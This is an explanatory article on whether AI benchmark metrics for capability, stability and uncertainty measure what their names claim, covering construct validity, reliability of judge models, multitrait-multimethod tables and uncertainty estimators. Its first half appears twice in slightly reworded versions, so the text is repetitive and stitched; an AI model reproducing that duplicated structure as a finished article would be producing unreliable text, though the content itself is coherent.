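# Do proxy metrics for AI uncertainty, stability and capability measure what their names say?

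## Constructs, proxy metrics and the meaning of validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these models are large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. A benchmark run might show that a model solved 82% of a set of mathematics problems. Most readers want to know something more general, such as whether the model can do mathematics, can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or would give the same answer tomorrow. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so researchers compute a number from the model's answers and name it after the quality, such as a "reasoning score" or an "uncertainty score". Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and anxiety long before computer scientists did, and they supplied most of the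 vocabulary for discussing it.

### From a construct to a number

Psychologists call the unobservable quality a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as an attribute, such as anxiety or numerical ability, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in their test performance. An operationalisation is a procedure for turning a construct into a number, and a proxy metric is the resulting number, which stands in for the construct.

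Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to other people. The simplest operationalisation uses income as the proxy, which assumes that status rises and falls with income and that data collectors can measure income without error. This proxy understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a proxy that caused real harm. Some American health systems used statistical models to pick patients for programmes of extra care, and many of those models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. But patients with poor access to care cost less than other patients with the same need. Jacobs and Wallach report an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that Black patients made up only 18% of the patients one such model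 selected.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to generative AI and splits the work into two steps. Systematisation narrows a broad idea to an explicit definition. Operationalisation then builds the instruments: classifiers, annotator guidelines, scoring rules and procedures for combining scores. People can therefore disagree about a metric because they define the concept differently, or because they share a definition but doubt that the procedure captures it. Experiments help a good deal with the second kind of disagreement but much less with the first.

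A researcher might define a model's uncertainty about a question as the spread of its answers when asked repeatedly, and operationalise it by asking ten times and computing the entropy of the answers. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread and is calculated as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits and a five-to-five split gives 1 bit. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0, so the metric does not measure uncertainty in the sense of the chance of being wrong.

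### The choices behind a benchmark score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, to show how the parts of a benchmark fit together. Each part is a choice that could have been made differently. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are word problems, and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer agrees with the reference answer.

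Someone has to choose the test items, and the choice matters more than it seems. Problems from an exam that forbids calculators tend to contain convenient numbers, so a model that does well on them may still fail when the numbers get large. Someone also has to decide how to word the instructions, which tools to provide (the model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator), how many attempts to allow, and how much randomness to allow in the model's choice of words. The scoring rule might be exact match, partial credit, a human rating, or a judgment by another language model.

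Aggregation then combines many item scores into one figure. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two models' answers to the same prompt and returns one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight preference as one, whereas Yorke spaced the five verdicts equally. The idea of a "better answer" gives no reason to prefer either spacing, though both led to the same conclusions in this case.

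Some published figures also depend on a statistical model fitted to a whole table of scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several such models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. One was a latent factor model, the standard tool in psychology for inferring unobserved abilities from the correlations between tests. It produced a dominant factor that appeared to be little more than a proxy for the language models' size. Kearns's own alternative, which represents size separately from ability, did not produce that factor from the same scores. What "capability" meant therefore depended on which statistical model was used.

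### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach write the simplest case as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where ĥₙ is the nth reading of a person's height, h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. If the person wears shoes every time, the readings agree with each other but their mean is too high.

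Their example of poor reliability is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably also measuring something else.

Language-model benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, with identical instructions and at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model choose its most probable next word every time. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. The overall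 score is therefore fairly reliable and individual verdicts much less so, and which of the two matters depends on how the result will be used.

Yorke's experiment also shows why repeatability cannot establish validity. When the judge had to give its verdict without reasoning, and several of the usual instructions were removed, only 5.6% of verdicts changed on a rerun. This made the judge much more reliable, but it also declared ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. Rerunning the judge cannot show whether those answers were equally good or whether a judge that does not reason misses differences between them.

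### Predictive evidence and its limits

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a proxy metric as a measure of its construct. Researchers in different disciplines disagree about what else "validity" should cover, but most would count the evidence below as relevant.

Predictive validity is the easiest kind to understand. An employer might test applicants with wooden blocks because the score may predict something the employer cares about, even though, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the employer has no interest in blocks. An obvious thing for an uncertainty score to predict is whether the answer was right, and the usual statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance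 and 1 is perfect separation. If three correct answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.5 and 0.9, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Researchers have tested questionnaires for language models in a similar way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared the models' self-reports with ratings of 2,500 responses they gave to behavioural prompts, and found a gap between the two. Without the ratings, the questionnaire scores could have been mistaken for descriptions of behaviour.

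Cronbach and Meehl use an invented test, X, to show that predicting an outcome doesn't establish what a test measures. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology examination. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. It isn't enough to establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Deciding between the two explanations takes other evidence. Suppose that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition then looks like a poor explanation and anxiety a decent one, provided that the current theory of anxiety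 predicts this pattern.

Whether a metric is valid depends heavily on the theory behind it, and that theory can change. In Cronbach and Meehl's other example, people first had reason to take the thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. They then found that different observers agreed on the reading and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why. By that point, if touch and the thermometer disagreed, the error was attributed to touch. So a new metric that disagrees with an old one is not necessarily the worse of the two.

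### Two constructs and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a practical way to lay out this sort of evidence. They regarded reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

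They asked for evidence of both convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different constructs can give different results. Checking both requires at least two constructs and two methods. The table below shows invented correlations across a group of language models. The constructs are reasoning and factual knowledge, and the methods are multiple-choice questions and free-text answers. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlation of a test with its own repetition.

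| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free text | Knowledge, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.92) | | |
| Reasoning, free text | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, free text | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.70 | (0.88) |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.55 and the two knowledge tests at 0.50, which is respectable convergence. Both figures exceed 0.30 and 0.28, the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method, so there is some discrimination as well. The trouble is in the 0.75 and the 0.70. A multiple-choice reasoning test agrees better with a multiple-choice knowledge test than with another test of reasoning. Agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring procedure is a method effect, and here it is larger than the effect of the construct. A researcher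 who had run only the multiple-choice tests might have reported that reasoning and knowledge go closely together in language models. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which nobody can check with fewer than three.)

The real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected were often worse. In one, from a study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also 0.46 with an objective measure of effort. The peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated 0.66 with each other, while the two objective measures correlated only 0.10. The raters apparently based both ratings on one general impression of each person.

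Another matrix compared knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, using verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation in the scores, the question format for a little over 21%, and the subject matter for a little over 11%. Campbell and Fiske thought the general factor might reflect technical competence, but might just as well reflect the multiple-choice format that all the tests shared, or how hard people tried. Separating these explanations would require methods that differ more and traits that have less in common.

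Failure to converge is ambiguous too. It may mean that neither method measures the construct, that only one does, or that the construct is not a single thing. Agreement can mislead when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach expect that COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, would correlate with rival programs that also count arrests instead of crimes, but the correlation would give no information about crimes that lead to no arrest. The layout is still in use, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 AI benchmarks.

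### What can change when the procedure changes

Changing one of the choices behind a metric may change the size of the result, the ranking of the models, or the direction of a trend. Some of these changes are much more harmful than others.

Researchers often compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If two metrics rank five models in the same order except for swapping the top two, the correlation is 0.9, so metrics can correlate highly and still disagree about which model is best.

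Changing the instructions given to a model can shift the scores it produces while barely changing their order. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used language models to score candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems, then repeated the scoring with other instructions, one set asking for a mark from 0 to 7 and another for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The scales of the scores shifted, but rank correlations stayed above 0.9 throughout. Such a shift is harmless when choosing the better of two candidates, but it would matter to someone who had set a fixed pass mark.

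Changes in ranking are a more serious problem, because many people use benchmarks to rank models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on a summarisation task under three versions of the prompt. The mean agreement between the rankings was τ = 0.683. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so, ignoring ties, roughly one pair in six changed order. The strong models stayed above the weak ones, but the order within each group changed. In Yorke's experiment, three runs of the judge with nothing changed placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because its neighbours' scores were so close. Removing the judge's reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average score against its one opponent, o3-mini, from 53.45 to 49.36. This small drop took it below 50, the score at which the two models are level.

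The choice of items can also change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that 29.5% of model pairs change order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

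## Constructs, proxy metrics and the meaning of validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these models are large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. A benchmark result might be that a model solved 82% of a set of mathematics problems. Most readers care less about those particular problems than about whether the model can do mathematics, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or whether it would give the same answer tomorrow. Researchers can't observe these qualities directly, so they compute a number from the model's answers and name it after the quality, such as a reasoning score or an uncertainty score. Psychologists had the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety long before computer scientists did, and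 they supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing it.

### From a construct to a number

Psychologists call an unobservable quality a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as an attribute, such as anxiety or numerical ability, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in their test performance. An operationalisation is a specific procedure for turning a construct into a number. The resulting number, which stands in for the construct, is a proxy metric.

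Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to other people. The simplest operationalisation uses income as the proxy, which assumes that status rises and falls with income and that income can be measured without error. It would underestimate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. In another of their examples, the mismatch between proxy and construct caused harm. Some American health systems used statistical models to pick patients for extra care programmes, and many of those models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of need. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach report, found that Black patients made up only 18% of the patients selected by one such model.

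Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this approach to generative AI and split measurement into two steps. Systematisation narrows a broad idea to an explicit definition. Operationalisation then builds the instruments, such as classifiers, annotator guidelines, scoring rules and procedures for combining scores. People can therefore disagree about a metric because they define the idea differently, or because they share a definition but doubt that the procedure captures it. Experiments help a good deal with the second kind of disagreement but much less with the first.

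A researcher might define a model's uncertainty about a question as the spread of its answers when asked repeatedly, and operationalise it by asking ten times and computing the entropy of the answers. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits and a five-to-five split gives 1 bit. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also scores 0, so this metric does not measure uncertainty if "uncertainty" means the chance of being wrong.

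### The choices behind a benchmark score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, to show how the parts of a benchmark fit together. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are word problems, and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only to answers that agree with the reference answer. The benchmark could have used a different construct, different items or a different scoring rule.

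The choice of test items matters more than it seems to. Problems from an exam that forbids calculators tend to contain convenient numbers, so a model that does well on them may still fail when the numbers are large. Evaluators also have to choose the wording of the instructions, the tools available (the model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator), the number of attempts, and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. The scoring rule might be exact match, partial credit, a human rating, or a rating by another language model.

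The next step is aggregation, which combines many item scores into one figure. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two models' answers to the same prompt and returns one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight preference as one, whereas Yorke spaced the five verdicts equally. The idea of a "better answer" gives no reason to prefer either spacing, though both led to the same conclusions here.

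Some published figures also depend on a statistical model that researchers fit to a table of scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several such models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. One was a latent factor model, the standard tool in psychology for inferring unobserved abilities from the correlations between tests. It produced a dominant factor that appeared to be little more than a stand-in for the size of the language models. Kearns's own alternative, which represents size separately from ability, did not have that factor. What was labelled "capability" therefore depended on the choice of statistical model, even though the scores were the same.

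### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach write the simplest case as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where ĥₙ is the nth reading of a person's height, h is the true height and εₙ is an error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. If the person wears shoes every time, the readings agree with each other, but their mean is too high.

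Their cautionary example is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score probably depended on something else.

Language-model benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, with identical instructions. The temperature was set to zero, which should make a model choose its most probable next word every time. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. The overall score is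 therefore fairly reliable and individual verdicts are much less so, and which of these matters depends on how the result will be used.

Yorke's experiment also shows why repeatability cannot establish validity. When the judge had to return a verdict without reasoning, and without several of the usual instructions, only 5.6% of verdicts changed on a rerun. This made the judge much more reliable, but it also declared ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. Rerunning the judge cannot show whether the tied answers really were equally good or whether a judge that does not reason misses differences.

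### Predictive evidence and its limits

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a proxy metric as a measure of its construct. Disciplines disagree about what else the word "validity" should cover.

Predictive evidence shows that a score predicts something its users care about. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, has no interest in blocks, only in what the score may predict. For an uncertainty score, an obvious thing to predict is whether the answer was right, and the usual statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three correct answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones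 have 0.5 and 0.9, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Researchers have put questionnaires for language models to a similar test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared the models' answers about themselves with ratings of 2,500 responses they gave to behavioural prompts, and found a gap between the two. Without the ratings, the questionnaire scores could have been mistaken for descriptions of behaviour.

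A test can predict an outcome without showing what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology examination. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) That correlation is enough for forecasting sweaty palms. But if the test's developer believes that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Suppose that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition then looks like a poor explanation and anxiety a decent one, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern.

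Judging whether a metric is valid depends heavily on theory, and the theory can change. Cronbach and Meehl's other example is the thermometer. People first had reason to take the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. They then found that different observers agreed on the reading and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same mark, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why. By that point, if touch and the thermometer disagreed, the error was in the judgment by touch. So when a new metric disagrees with an old one, the new one is not necessarily worse.

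### Two constructs and two methods

Four years after Cronbach and Meehl's paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a practical way to lay out this sort of evidence. Campbell and Fiske regarded reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible.

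They asked for two kinds of evidence together. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that researchers can distinguish measures of different constructs. Checking both requires at least two constructs and two methods. The table below gives invented correlations across a group of language models. The constructs are reasoning and factual knowledge, and the methods are multiple-choice questions and free-text answers. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

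| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free text | Knowledge, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.92) | | |
| Reasoning, free text | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, free text | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.70 | (0.88) |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.55 and the two knowledge tests at 0.50, which is respectable convergence. Both figures exceed 0.30 and 0.28, the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method, so there is some discrimination as well. The trouble is in the 0.75 and the 0.70. A multiple-choice reasoning test agrees better with a multiple-choice knowledge test than with another test of reasoning. Agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring procedure is a method effect, and here it outweighs the effect of the construct. A researcher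 who had run only the multiple-choice tests might have reported that reasoning and knowledge go closely together in language models. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which nobody can check with fewer than three constructs.)

The real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected were often worse. In one, from a study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also 0.46 with an objective measure of effort. The peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated 0.66 with each other, while the two objective measures correlated only 0.10. The raters apparently based both ratings on one general impression of each person.

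Another matrix covered knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, tested with verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist P. E. Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation in the scores, the question format for a little over 21%, and the subject matter for a little over 11%. Campbell and Fiske thought the general factor might just as well reflect the multiple-choice format that all the tests shared, or how hard people tried, as technical competence. Separating these explanations would require methods that differ more and traits that have less in common.

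It is also unclear what to conclude when two methods fail to converge. Perhaps neither measures the construct, or only one does, or the construct is not a single thing. Agreement can mislead when the methods share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach expect that COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, would correlate with rival programs that also count arrests in place of crimes. That correlation would be no evidence about crimes that lead to no arrest. The layout is still in use, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 AI benchmarks.

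### What can change when the procedure changes

When researchers change one of the choices behind a metric, the magnitude of the result, the ranking of the models, or the direction of a trend may change. Only a change in magnitude alone is harmless when comparing models.

Researchers often compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. If two metrics rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9, so two metrics can correlate highly and still disagree about which model is best.

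*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used language models to score candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems, then repeated the scoring with other instructions, including one set that asked for a mark from 0 to 7 and another that asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. The scale of the scores changed, but their order hardly did, with rank correlations above 0.9 throughout. The change in scale would still matter to anyone using a fixed pass mark.

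Changes in ranking are a bigger problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on a summarisation task under three versions of the prompt. The mean agreement between rankings was τ = 0.683. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so, ignoring ties, roughly one pair in six changed places. The strong models stayed ahead of the weak ones, but the exact order changed. In Yorke's experiment, three unchanged runs of the judge placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because its neighbours' scores were so close. Switching to a bare verdict lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average score against its one opponent, o3-mini, from 53.45 to 49.36. That shift of about four points is small, but it crosses 50, the score at which the two models are level.

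The choice of items can also change how models rank. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. These changes may reflect real differences in knowledge rather than measurement error, since one model may know more science than another. An overall "knowledge" ranking therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes.

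The choice of metric can change the apparent trend in AI progress, and so how people describe that progress. Kearns notes that different metrics can lead to conflicting accounts in the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose that a task takes ten steps, and that successively larger models get each step right with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Measured per step, progress is steady. If credit requires all ten steps, and errors are independent, the scores are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Both scoring rules rank the models in the same order, but the second makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

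Two metrics called "instability" can even show opposite trends in the same data. Suppose a new model makes 50 errors per 1,000 questions where the old one made 100, and the errors that come and go between runs fall from 40 to 30. A metric that counts these erratic errors per question shows instability falling, while one that measures their share of all errors shows it rising from 40% to 60%.

### How often benchmark authors check

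Bean and colleagues studied how common this checking is. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A reviewer answered 21 questions about each article's construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

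Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Exact match was used for at least some of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity. The benchmark was compared with others for similar constructs in 35.2%, and the models were compared with a human baseline in 32.4%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest didn't help readers judge whether a two-point gap between models was more than noise.

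The 53.4% is, if anything, too high, because it includes articles that only suggest their design is closer to what users want, which is much weaker evidence than a table of correlations across methods. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Bean and colleagues had second reviewers repeat the work on 46 of the articles. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

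## Several ways to compute a language model's uncertainty

"Uncertainty" in a language model can mean at least two things. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of estimation methods by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), defines it as dispersion, or how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs, and uses "confidence" for the model's belief that its answer is correct. Researchers can check confidence against a reference answer, but they have no true value of dispersion to compare an estimate with. Papers often use the two words interchangeably, so the name of an uncertainty estimator (a procedure that assigns an uncertainty score to a model's answer) is a poor guide to what it measures.

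### The probability of the answer's words

Before each token (a word or word fragment), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer y, each given the question x and the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A sequence probability, even when corrected for length, depends on how a model phrases its answer as well as on how sure it is of the content. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives the one-token answer "Paris" a probability of 0.5. It also gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, followed by "is" at 0.9 and "Paris" at 0.9, so "It is Paris" has a sequence probability of 0.41. The longer answer looks less certain, though it names the same city. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities,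 as *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) does. The scores are then 0.50 for "Paris" and 0.74 for "It is Paris", so the longer answer looks more certain.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and computed the length-corrected probability of each answer after different prompts. With the same models and answers, the mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

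Token entropy, a related estimator, uses the whole probability distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the chosen token. It shows whether other tokens were also likely, but those tokens might begin a different answer, such as another city, or just another wording of the same answer.

### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

A researcher can measure dispersion more directly by sampling the answer repeatedly and computing the entropy, as in the earlier ten-run example. The figures below use natural logarithms, so a five-to-five split gives 0.69 nats, which equals 1 bit.

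Suppose two models each answer the question about France ten times. Model A answers "Paris" five times and "It is Paris" five times. Model B answers "Lyon" nine times and "Paris" once. If every distinct wording counts as a separate answer, the entropies are:

- A: −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69
- B: −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

Model A appears to be about twice as uncertain as model B, though it named the same city every time.

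Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers usually go in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model typically judges. The researcher adds up the shares within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Model A now has one group with a share of 1, and model B has two groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

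| | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (always Paris) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Model B (mostly Lyon) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Semantic entropy and entropy over wordings give opposite orders here. Semantic entropy is the better choice for someone who wants to know whether the model would name the same city again. Entropy over wordings would suit a programmer whose software breaks when the phrasing changes. Neither score measures whether the model names the correct capital.

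Semantic entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the judge treats "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers, the entropy is too high. If it groups Paris with Lyon because both are French cities, model B's entropy falls to zero. Liang and colleagues list several ways to decide whether answers have the same meaning, including another language model's verdict and a numerical similarity between sentences, and these may produce different groups. In their experiments, though, variation in phrasing within one meaning was only weakly correlated with correctness, so grouping seems to discard little that helps predict errors.

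Either entropy can miss uncommon answers when it is computed from few samples. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from ten samples about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). More samples would help, but each one requires another run of the model.

### Confidence the model states

Asking the model how confident it is takes much less computation. A researcher might ask for a probability, or a whole number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks for a verdict of true or false, and records the probability of the token for "true". P(True) is therefore the token probability of a verdict on the answer, not of the answer's wording.

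The confidence a model expresses can depend heavily on how it is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used three ways to ask five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. For the choice, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. The rank correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for treating them as one quantity.

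Part of the explanation is that about 87% of the stated confidences were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the models' choices were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under that scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where their stated confidence was at least 90.

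Smaller changes to the request have smaller effects. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, and the stated probabilities moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model's ratings when it wrote its own answer correlated 0.63 with its ratings when the prompt supplied the answer. This indicates moderate reliability, and the correlation is much higher than those between formats in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

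Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang found that models gave different confidence to two accepted forms of the same correct answer, and that the models' confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one supplied in the prompt.

A model's stated confidence may measure how committed it is to an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct, which is useful but not quite what most people mean by confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and reported their confidence, then decided later whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Across four models, stated confidence predicted the later decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same pattern held in four reasoning models, which work through a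 problem at length before answering. Token probabilities, by contrast, predicted abstention only about as well as their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones would suggest.

### The size of a conformal prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time. A model that needs four answers to reach that rate seems less certain than a model that needs one, so some researchers use the average size of the set as a measure of uncertainty.

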